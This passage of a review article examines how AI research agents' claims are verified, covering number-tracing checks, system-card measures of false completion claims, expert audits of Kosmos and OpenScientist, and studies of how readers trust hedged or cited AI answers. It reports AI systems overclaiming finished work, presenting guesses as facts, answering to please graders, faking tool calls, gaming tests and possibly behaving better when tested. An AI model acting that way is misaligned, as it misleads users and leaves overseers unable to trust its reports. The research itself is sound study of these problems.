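Because chance matches are so common, looking for a number in the files is almost useless as a test. In the labelled samples it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also looks at what each number is supposed to describe. It uses no language model and works in four steps:

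1. It takes a number from the paper, together with the surrounding words or the table's row label, column heading and caption.
2. It searches the result files that the agent's programs wrote for entries that round to this number.
3. It scores each matching entry by how many words its label and file name share with the passage in the paper.
4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if its score passes a fixed threshold and beats all ten.

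In one paper, the agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 labeled as that kind of entropy and certified the number. In another paper, the agent reported 0.1000 as an experimental result. This value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not certify it.

The program certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. On papers that the researchers had set aside during development, 27 of the 29 certified results (93%) were traceable. These samples deliberately included many certified results. In an ordinary paper from the benchmark, the program would certify only about a quarter of the results.

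Of the 126 numbers that the program did not certify, 80 were also traceable. A reader who took "not verified" to mean "false" would have rejected these 80 sound numbers along with 46 unsupported ones. The program tended to miss a number when the sentence contained several others, when the files held many similar results, or when an unrelated entry shared more words with the passage, none of which makes the number less likely to be right. A failure to verify reflects the search and the state of the files, much like "not enough information" in the claim-checking benchmarks. A checker would need a record that contradicts a number to call it false.

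A certified number can also be wrong, because the program traces it to a run without asking whether the experiment was any good.

Language models can also check whether numbers are traceable, but they make different errors from the program. Given the three best-matching entries for each number, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. Among numbers that the researchers had not used to tune any method, Claude and the program both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. A reviewer could accept the numbers that pass both checks and spend the time on the rest.

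Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the program on 99 of the benchmark's papers. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. It certified 14% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had done well with the judge, but the judge checks only a few headline numbers in each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable each agent's numbers are. However, the program finds only about a third of traceable numbers overall, so it must work much better on some agents' files than on others to have certified 76% for one agent. Part of the gap may come from how clearly each agent labels its results.

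### What developers report about their own models

AI companies also look for false reports of finished work before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published with the model, includes a measure of "false completion claims", which are claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. An AI investigator tested the model in about 2,900 sessions, many of them simulated, and another model scored the transcripts. Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6.

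Anthropic warns that these scores are useful mainly for comparing models, so they do not measure how often a user will encounter a false claim. On OverclaimBench, Sonnet 5 misled in 83% of its incomplete reviews. The two results are compatible because a model may improve on its predecessor and still report badly on long, tedious tasks.

The same document reports that Anthropic reviewed tens of thousands of transcripts from the model's training and found a clear increase in invented information, especially where a task did not supply enough information to solve it. In one case, a user asked for the total price of three water heaters from an online catalogue, and wanted only the figure. The model could not open the catalogue. In its private reasoning it called its estimates speculation and tried several totals, then answered "$8,400.00". The answer did not show that it was a guess, and the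 requested format left no room for a caveat. In other cases, the model gave an answer that its reasoning had shown to be wrong, because it expected a grader to want that answer. These examples come from training, so they do not show how often the released model does this.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a later model, Mythos 5.1, was less likely than previous ones to claim falsely that it had completed a task. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work. Developers' own tests suggest some improvement, at least at Anthropic, but Anthropic chooses the scenarios and uses its own models to score the results. Sonnet 5 also said more often than earlier models that it thought it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, these results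 would look too good.

### What a supervisor can learn from text alone

Most users see an agent's answer but not its log. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue, and offer two proofs, that a supervisor who sees only the answer cannot reliably tell answers based on knowledge from plausible inventions, however capable the model is.

In the first example, someone asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should give the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. Suppose the model's response depends only on the question. Then its probability of giving that conclusion is the same in both cases, and so is its probability of declining. If we allow an error rate of ε, honesty requires a probability of at least 1 − ε for the correct answer in the first case and at least 1 − ε for declining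 in the second. These add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below one half, so no such model can meet both requirements.

The proof is sound, but it requires one fixed model to be honest in two different worlds. A real model has to be honest only in the actual world, and its weights come from text written there. If Dr. Yamamoto's study were well known, training would probably have left some trace of it in the model's weights. The argument applies better to facts that can't be determined from the training text, such as whether an agent ran a certain experiment this morning.

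In the second proof, the model can look up documents, so it could in principle answer in one world and decline in the other. But it has to learn to do so from the rewards of a supervisor who can do only a limited amount of checking, which is not enough to confirm this answer. The supervisor therefore sees the same question and answer in both worlds and gives the same reward. Training on that reward cannot teach the model to distinguish the two worlds.

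This result assumes that the supervisor never has the resources to make the check, and that the model learns nothing useful from questions that are easier to check. The second assumption is doubtful. A model rewarded for declining to answer easily checked questions when its documents don't contain the answer might do the same on questions that are harder to check, and Damani and colleagues found that calibration training partly carried over to new sets of questions. Mason and Anand limit their claim to supervising models already in use and set retraining aside. They also note that a computer has checked their proofs, but that whether the definitions fit real systems is still open to argument.

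Their experiments give less support to the idea that text carries no signal. Models from four open-weight families stated more confidence in invented answers than in correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36, where guessing gives 0.5. A supervisor could still use this signal by reversing it, which would give AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.72. Response length also helped, with an AUROC of 0.63, because invented answers tended to be longer. In Igoe and colleagues' biology tests, the probabilities stated by GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 pointed the right way without reversal. Mason and Anand propose showing the supervisor how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. This measure reached an AUROC of 0.757, but it failed on citations, because the models produced invented citations with more certainty than real ones.

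The proofs do not apply to a supervisor who also has a trustworthy record of the work. Such a supervisor can easily check the log to see whether an agent opened a file. But outsiders often lack these records. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had public execution traces or random seeds, which are needed to reproduce a run.

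Agents may also tamper with the record, so a log is good evidence only if the agent cannot alter it. Smyth and colleagues recount an incident in which OpenAI's agents tried to game a test and expected the scorer to inspect their logs. The evaluation group METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

### Labels on data and on output

Readers would not need the log if each statement were reliably labeled with its evidential status. Some research agents, such as Kosmos, already link statements in their reports to code or papers. Two proposals from 2026 go further and define formal labels, one for the data agents use and the other for what they write.

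The first comes from earth science. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling every dataset, in machine-readable form, as direct observations, satellite estimates, the output of a free-running simulation or a *reanalysis*, which blends a model with observations. The label would also list valid comparisons. These files look alike once a program has loaded them. In one case, an agent subtracted a reanalysis of past climate from a simulation of the future and presented the difference as climate change, although part of it was the model's usual error. Both datasets were sound, and only a later review caught the mistake.

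Kuznetsov and colleagues draw on 28 incidents of this and other kinds from four systems that their group runs. The incidents show that such mistakes occur, but not how often, and the paper reports no test of whether labels would prevent them. The strongest figure it cites is from another team's study of seven water-cycle tasks, in which the share of tasks that agents solved at the first attempt rose from about 5% to 82% when they had to use a set of validated tools instead of writing their own code. That is evidence for the tools, though from very few tasks. Labels on data could also be lost when the agent writes its report, as they were when software copied enzyme names from one database entry to the next.

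*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* labels the output itself. It links claims to evidence and, to distinguish an unmeasured value from a low one, requires a system to record a missing measurement as missing, with a reason, instead of entering a zero or a default score.

Early tests suggest that filling in such a record correctly is much harder than designing it. The developers tried two automatic methods for distinguishing claims that the evidence does not address from claims that it contradicts. Both had an AUROC of 0.8 out of 100, where guessing gives 50, so they ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. This is possibly because a passage that contradicts a claim tends to share more words with it than a passage on another subject does, so a method that looks for shared words would mistake contradiction for relevance. In a different test, the system lost the text containing the right answer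 before it reached the model in 118 of 221 selected cases. A repair kept the text in all 221, but the developers did not measure whether the answers improved.

The best result was assigning 137 of 150 test questions to the right subject area, but that has little bearing on whether a claim's label is correct. People affiliated with the company that makes the system ran all of these tests, though they published the failures, which makes their account more credible. They have proposed a study in which people judge whether the linked evidence supports each claim, but they have not yet carried it out.

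## Expert checks of AI research reports and proposals

Even if a log confirms that an agent ran an analysis and copied the right number into its report, the analysis may be unsuitable or the conclusion may not follow from it. To find out, someone who knows the field has to repeat the analysis or carry out the proposed experiment. This takes much longer than generating the report, so the published checks are small and mostly cover systems from 2025 or earlier.

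### Kosmos, which cites a source for every statement

Kosmos, a research system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research question and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, its agents write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. It then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a notebook (a file containing the code and its results).

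In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had experts check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the cited code or papers. For statements from data analysis, the expert analysed the same dataset independently. For statements about the literature, the expert searched for support. For statements that combined or interpreted results, the expert judged whether the inference was reasonable. The statement counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

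| Kind of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

The figure for synthesis matters most because synthesis statements go beyond what Kosmos directly analysed or read, yet carry citations like the rest. One such statement came from a study of how cooling protects the brains of mice. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of brain fats in cooled mice, compared with 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos wrote that this "modest yet coherent shift" pointed to a mechanism that could help preserve the brain's cell membranes. The expert rejected this, partly because untreated mice fell in between and did not differ clearly from either group. A reader who followed the citation could check the percentages, but they don't show that the shift protects the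 membranes.

Even 57.9% may be too high. The experts were told to assume that the results behind each synthesis statement were correct, so an inference could count as accurate even if the underlying analysis was wrong or nobody had tested the inference. In the same mouse study, Kosmos concluded that the cooled brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the dataset contained only the amounts present at one moment, so it couldn't show how fast the brain was making the building blocks.

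With only 19 synthesis statements, the true share of accurate ones could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between synthesis statements and the other two kinds, of which 70 of 83 were accurate. The developers chose the three reports and call them representative. Later systems may do better.

The experts also did not see the citations, so they judged whether each statement was right, not whether the cited notebook or paper supported it. Each discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims. At the overall error rate, about five of those would be wrong, and a reader would have to check all of them to find the errors. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important.

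### Accurate calculations and overconfident explanations

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), a study by researchers outside the company, compared three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation biology with random alternatives. For instance, if five particular genes predict how cells respond to radiation, they should predict it better than five genes picked at random.

- **DNA repair.** Kosmos proposed that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. Across four cell lines the relationship ran weakly in the opposite direction, and 76% of random five-gene sets had one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat classed the hypothesis as false.
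- **Breast cancer cells.** Kosmos proposed that two genes, OGT and CDO1, each predict part of the response. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. OGT did no better than a third of random genes. Nusrat and Nusrat counted CDO1 as a well-supported discovery.
- **Prostate cancer.** Kosmos proposed that 12 genes predict whether the disease returns after treatment. They ranked 248 patients by risk better than 98% of random 12-gene sets did, but on a second measure 37% of random sets did at least as well. The verdict was "uncertain".

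Two of these verdicts are less certain than they sound. The DNA-repair hypothesis was tested on only four cell lines, and two rankings of four items will match perfectly, in the same or reverse order, one time in 12 by chance. Such data could hardly confirm or refute the hypothesis, so "unsupported" would be a better label than "false". The CDO1 verdict relies on the same data that Kosmos had searched, and about 39 of Nusrat and Nusrat's 10,000 random genes did as well as CDO1. A system that searches thousands of genes could easily pick one of these without having discovered anything about radiation, so a proper test would require new cells.

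*OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, open-source system of the same name that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers checked its work in four medical case studies and found a similar contrast between calculation and explanation. In one, OpenScientist compared brain cells with and without the protein tangles typical of Alzheimer's disease. The changes in gene activity it reported correlated almost perfectly (0.983) with those an expert calculated. But its explanation, which it called a "fundamental discovery", relied partly on a gene whose activity had fallen by only about 1%. That drop was statistically significant, but even a tiny effect can be when there are enough data.

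In another case study, OpenScientist predicted people's survival from proteins in their blood. Its model ranked third against published models on the same data. But OpenScientist presented links between immune signals and ageing with more confidence than the literature supports.

A third case study used data on blood tests for Alzheimer's disease from 325 people. Every result in OpenScientist's report matched the script that produced it, and its choice of the best blood test agreed with a separate human analysis. But the researchers had found and corrected several errors over ten runs. At first OpenScientist read empty cells as zeros, so it counted people with no brain scan result as having a negative one. It also treated duplicate records as different people. Checking a paper's score against a re-run, as Google Research's *Science One Framework* does, might not catch such errors, because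 the script would repeat them. The published analysis came from the final run, after experts had cleaned the data and added instructions, so it shows what the system can do with a lot of help.

In the fourth case study, OpenScientist proposed four hypotheses about how multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, develops. It then tested them on a second set of patient data and, as a useful control, on a set in which the researchers had shuffled the disease-stage labels, so that any link between gene activity and stage was due to chance. OpenScientist found support for three of the hypotheses in the real data. According to the paper's abstract, OpenScientist distinguished true signal from the randomised controls, but according to the discussion, some hypotheses kept their statistical support after the shuffling.

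OpenScientist rejected the fourth hypothesis, which held that the decisive change comes between the first and second stages of the disease. In the real data, 268 genes changed in activity between those stages, compared with 615 between healthy cells and the first stage. Roberts and colleagues praise the system for abandoning its own idea. They also treat the shuffled data as confirmation because they gave the same ranking, with 27 genes against 112. But the ranking in the shuffled data can't reflect the course of the disease. Something else, such as the number of samples in each group, may have produced it in both datasets. OpenScientist noticed that the shuffled data had an unusually weak signal, but it suggested reprocessing them to recover the signal.

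The developers took part in this evaluation, and at least four of the researchers had also worked on Kosmos, so it was not an outside audit. It also gives no accuracy rate for individual statements, so we can't tell from it whether synthesis has improved since Kosmos.

Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, tested more recent models in five simulated worlds whose hidden laws they knew. Each world had about five laws, which a model had to discover by running experiments. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the simulated chemistry. But the score counted only correct laws, so a model lost nothing by adding plausible false ones. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge this and hope to penalise false laws in future versions. Newer models discovered more laws, but the current results don't show whether they are also less likely to overclaim.

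### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Before anyone has tried an idea, reviewers can judge only how promising it looks. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how accurate such judgments proved once the ideas were carried out. In an earlier study, reviewers had scored ideas for research on prompting language models, some written by experts and the others by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

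Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning who had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers about the results. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers. The table gives average scores out of 10 before and after the ideas were carried out.

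| Score | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 → 4.7 | 4.9 → 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 → 3.9 | 4.4 → 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 → 4.1 | 4.8 → 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 → 3.4 | 4.6 → 4.0 |

The AI ideas began with a clear lead on every score and ended slightly behind. The final difference could be due to chance when each idea counts once, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but not that they were worse. Stricter reviewing in the second round can't easily explain the lost advantage, because it should have lowered the scores of the human ideas by about as much.

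Poor execution is also an unlikely cause. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects about equally on code quality and on how faithfully they followed the original idea. Six of the AI ideas were tested without a planned evaluation by human judges because it would have taken too much time and money. In at least one case, that evaluation had been a main reason for the reviewers' excitement. But the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further when Si and colleagues left those six out.

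The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they saw that some methods barely improved on simple alternatives. They also noticed that comparisons were missing and that methods needed a lot of computing power, problems they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals. The models in SoundnessBench likewise approved many unsound proposals.

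On most measures, an idea's score before it was tried was only weakly related to its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those that seemed more exciting beforehand tended to be less exciting afterwards. Expert opinion about an untested idea was therefore a poor guide to the result, and experts favoured the AI ideas more than the results justified. Language models may be especially good at writing proposals that sound novel and complete, but the study did not test this.

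All the ideas concerned prompting, which takes few resources to study, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old. With feedback, newer models designed better experiments than human experts in TasteVal, and they may also propose ideas that hold up better when tested. Si and colleagues' result is still a reason not to judge newer models' ideas by review scores alone.

### The A-Lab's claim to have made new materials

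An experiment can leave a claim in doubt if the evidence allows more than one interpretation. At the A-Lab, part of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, software chooses compounds to make and plans the recipes, and robots mix and heat the ingredients. The laboratory then measures how each product scatters X-rays, and software compares the pattern with the one expected for the target compound and classifies the attempt as a success or failure.

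In November 2023 the A-Lab's developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. It had attempted 58, all predicted by computer and absent from a major database of known crystals. According to Helix (2026), other chemists quickly objected on social media.

Some of the critics then published a detailed re-analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined the 41 compounds and two more that the laboratory had made with human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was new. They thought the software had misidentified most of the products and that the rest were already known.

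About two thirds were probably known compounds with a less orderly structure than predicted. In a crystal that contains two metals, each metal may have its own positions, or the two may be scattered at random over the same positions. The predicted structures were orderly, but chemists had often already made the random versions. Chemists can't always distinguish the two arrangements with X-rays, particularly if the metals have similar numbers of electrons.

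Leeman and colleagues also criticise the A-Lab for treating a target as new when it was absent from the database of known crystals, which omits many known compounds, especially disordered ones. Some systems in the claim-checking benchmarks similarly treated a failure to find a record as evidence that none existed. Leeman and colleagues add that researchers must not only find a good match with the expected X-ray pattern but also rule out known materials that could explain the pattern equally well.

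VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied with more evidence that the products contained the right elements, but conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. He also said that the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The evidence on elements doesn't answer the main objection, because the orderly and random versions of a compound contain the same elements.

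The developers corrected the *Nature* paper in 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that readers had misinterpreted the claim of novelty, which meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. They re-analysed the other 40 by hand and confirmed 36, while the results for four were inconclusive. Independent reviewers assessed this re-analysis.

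The corrected paper no longer claims that the materials were new to science, which was the strongest reason for public interest in the result. The correction does not settle what the A-Lab made. Leeman and colleagues think the software misidentified most of the products, while Szymanski and colleagues think it was right about 36 of 40. Different structures can produce nearly the same X-ray pattern, so even a careful match may not rule out the critics' explanation.

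The phrase "41 new compounds" combined the claim that the A-Lab had made the compounds with the claim that they were new. The A-Lab tested whether it could make them, although chemists disagree about the result. Making them could not test whether they were new, which the A-Lab had only inferred.

### Proposals that held up in the laboratory

Some AI proposals have succeeded in laboratory tests. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Google system in which AI agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. The researchers asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and experts helped select candidates from its suggestions. In tests on cells, several of the proposed drugs and combinations killed leukaemia cells selectively, at concentrations realistic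 for patients. Co-Scientist also proposed new targets for treating scarring of the liver, and tests on small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells supported them.

In a third case, the researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA end up in many species of bacteria. Its explanation matched the results of one group's unpublished experiments. Co-Scientist had no access to those results, so its explanation was an extrapolation, even though the group had already tested the same claim.

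These tests are stronger evidence than reviewers' scores, and they show that a plausible AI proposal can be right. They don't show how often unselected proposals would be right, because scientists set the goals and helped choose what to test. A drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may still fail in patients.

Checking proposals against the literature may have contributed to the success. Gottweis and colleagues found that Co-Scientist produced fewer implausible hypotheses that merely seemed new when its reviewing agent could search the web. Its tournament ratings also rose the longer the system worked, but AI agents assigned those ratings before any laboratory test.

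Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which mainly covers developments in 2025, reports that few AI discoveries have been confirmed by experiment. It notes that experiments are slow and expensive, so scientists are unlikely to test an AI hypothesis without good reason to expect a useful result. The proposals that reach a laboratory are therefore likely to be more promising than most, and even a complete count of their successes and failures would probably make untested proposals look more reliable than they are.

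## How readers treat marked and unmarked claims

Repeating an analysis can take an expert days, so most readers judge an AI-written claim by its wording and citations. Correctly marking a claim as untested may not be enough to help them. Scientists who cited prophetic examples from patents almost never made clear that the experiments were hypothetical, even though the verb tense in the patents showed it. No published experiment appears to have tested how readers respond to the same technical claims with and without a label such as "tested" or "extrapolated". The closest studies add expressions of doubt, citations or records of the work, and measure what people then believe or do.

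### What people infer from a model's wording

A model may produce useful information about its own reliability that readers never see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability a model gave to its answer with readers' estimates of the chance that the answer was right. The readers were 301 people in the United States, most without expert knowledge of the subjects. They saw the question and the model's explanation, but not the probability the model gave. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

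The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations did only slightly better than guessing, at 0.59 to 0.60. On the exam questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the models wrote that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", in explanations of different lengths. Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain, but also when the explanation was longer. They were most confident after the longest explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, and least after a bare statement of about nine words. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. A detailed description of an untested procedure might persuade readers in the same way.

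Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's probability. With these responses, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at recognising wrong answers, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Across the exam experiments, readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model.

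Small differences in wording strongly affect whether readers rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Plain statements matter most, because models seldom express confidence or doubt unless asked. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou note that people rely on plain statements even more than on confidently worded ones. Readers apparently take an unmarked claim to be firm.

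Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages besides English. Participants read a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, then chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. The researchers also measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it answered exam questions in confident language. They multiplied this error rate by the rate at which participants relied on the replies to estimate how often a reader would rely on a wrong answer.

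| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers relied on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, the estimates ranged from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese. These figures are rough because the two rates come from different questions, and because the participants never saw the answer, whereas a real reader might notice that it was absurd.

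### What hedges did to people's answers

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier experiment on whether expressions of doubt help people get the right answer. The researchers gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them research the answers however they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had written in 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that half of Copilot's answers were wrong. For two of those groups, they added a hedge to a random half of the answers.

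| What the group saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, most likely because seeing some hedges made people more careful about all the answers. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate that an answer was wrong, and people in this group were about as accurate on answers without hedges (73.6%) as on answers with them (75.7%). They still did no better than the group without AI, though this was a harsh test because the assistant was wrong half the time.

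The impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. This is a concern for technical writing, where authors usually express doubt impersonally.

### Doctors who read the citations

A citation is often the only sign in an AI's answer that someone has tested a claim. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined how doctors use citations. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answers of an AI system based on Llama 4 Scout, with the passages it cited, and judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer. Finally, they could change their own answers.

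The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of this gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time, as there was no comparison group without the AI to rule this out. The table covers the cases in which only the doctor or only the system was right at first.

| | Doctor found a citation supportive | Doctor found none supportive |
|---|---|---|
| System right: doctor corrected a wrong answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
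| System wrong: doctor kept a right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When doctors thought a passage supported the system's wrong answer, they usually gave up a right answer for it. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without proving the claim. They suggest systems should show whether a source proves an answer or merely matches its subject.

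Trusting the citations was still a reasonable policy on average. When most of the doctors who rated a question found a supportive citation, the system was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. The 35% comes from only 23 decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. It is also unclear whether supportive citations led doctors to accept the answers. The doctors rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, and those already inclined to accept it may have read the passages more generously. An experiment that paired right and wrong answers with good and bad citations could separate these explanations.

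Other studies of medical experts also found that wrong advice can lead them to abandon a correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts with AI advice estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and judged whether it was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed that judgement to agree with the AI. They corrected an error in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

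Explanations do not reliably protect people from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. Chanda and colleagues used a common remedy, asking doctors to decide before they saw the AI's answer, but the doctors still gave up right answers.

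### Scientists and engineers with evidence marks

Marks could in principle be more precise than a citation at the end of a sentence. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an AI's answer into claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. It also lists relevant claims the answer left out. They tested it with 26 scientists and research engineers at NASA, who edited AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration. Each participant did one task with this interface and the other with an ordinary interface that linked to source passages.

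Participants trusted the language model less when they used the claim-by-claim interface, rating their trust at 3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22 without it. But they kept about as much of the model's draft, with a similarity score of 0.75 compared with 0.73, where 1 means no changes. They also found the claim-by-claim interface harder to use.

Lack of time probably explains part of this. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half mentioned time constraints, and one wrote of having "depended on the AI more" because of them. The similarity score also measures how much people edited, not whether they fixed the errors, so someone who checked a sound paragraph and left it alone would appear to have relied on the AI completely. With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a moderate change in behaviour. It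 does show that marking claims can change experts' stated views of a model without clearly changing how they use its text.

Some researchers are willing to trust unmarked summaries. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly used an AI system for literature reviews, and 35% reported high trust in its summaries and reports without further checking. The 40 participants who were researchers did not differ detectably from the rest. These are stated attitudes, and people may check more carefully when their own work depends on the result.

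Experts sometimes notice when a citation is irrelevant. A participant in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) said of one, "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection." A program that checked only whether the cited paper existed would have accepted that citation.

### Looking for errors with and without audit agents

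A reader with access to the records of the work can check them as well as judge the text. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every step of its work. Scientists can query these records through AI "audit agents" that search the files, trace a claim to its evidence and point to the relevant code.

To test whether audit agents help people find errors, Queen and colleagues produced an AI-written paper about one of the system's own projects, on predicting the effects of protein mutations, and inserted 36 errors that misrepresented the code or the records. They had language models propose the errors, removed the easy ones, and manually removed duplicates and those that would be almost impossible to find in an hour. Eight machine-learning researchers, randomly split into two groups of four, had an hour to review the paper. One group had the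 paper and the code, while the other also had the full records and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The paper's abstract describes this as 14 times as many errors, but the four reviewers without audit agents found only one inserted error between them. If they had found two, the ratio would have been seven. The size of the advantage is therefore very uncertain, though the gap between the groups is large for such a small study.

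The experiment also doesn't show what caused the advantage. The group without audit agents had no access to the saved records and was not allowed to use any AI tools. Many researchers would now use such tools to review code. A comparison with reviewers who had an ordinary coding agent would show how much the audit system itself adds.

An AI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, decided which findings matched the inserted errors. It gave the same matches in five repeated runs for 53 of the 54 findings, and the researchers settled two doubtful cases by hand. Findings that matched no inserted error may still be correct, since an AI-written paper may contain other errors.

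Even with an audit agent, the average reviewer missed about 90% of the inserted errors within the hour. The agents also made mistakes. In one session, an agent reported a numerical inconsistency but withdrew it after the reviewer pointed to a figure showing that the two numbers measured different things. A less knowledgeable reviewer might have reported a sound result as an error.

A separate test suggests that altered claims are much harder to detect without the records. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report by their system and altered 25 of them. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as the auditor, identified the altered claims with an F1 of 0.97 when it had the records and 0.27 when it had only the report. Part of the drop reflects sensible caution, because the model could answer "uncertain" but only "misrepresented" counted as a detection. But a person who reads only the report also has nothing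 in the wording to distinguish most of the altered claims from the genuine ones.

### Who bears the harm

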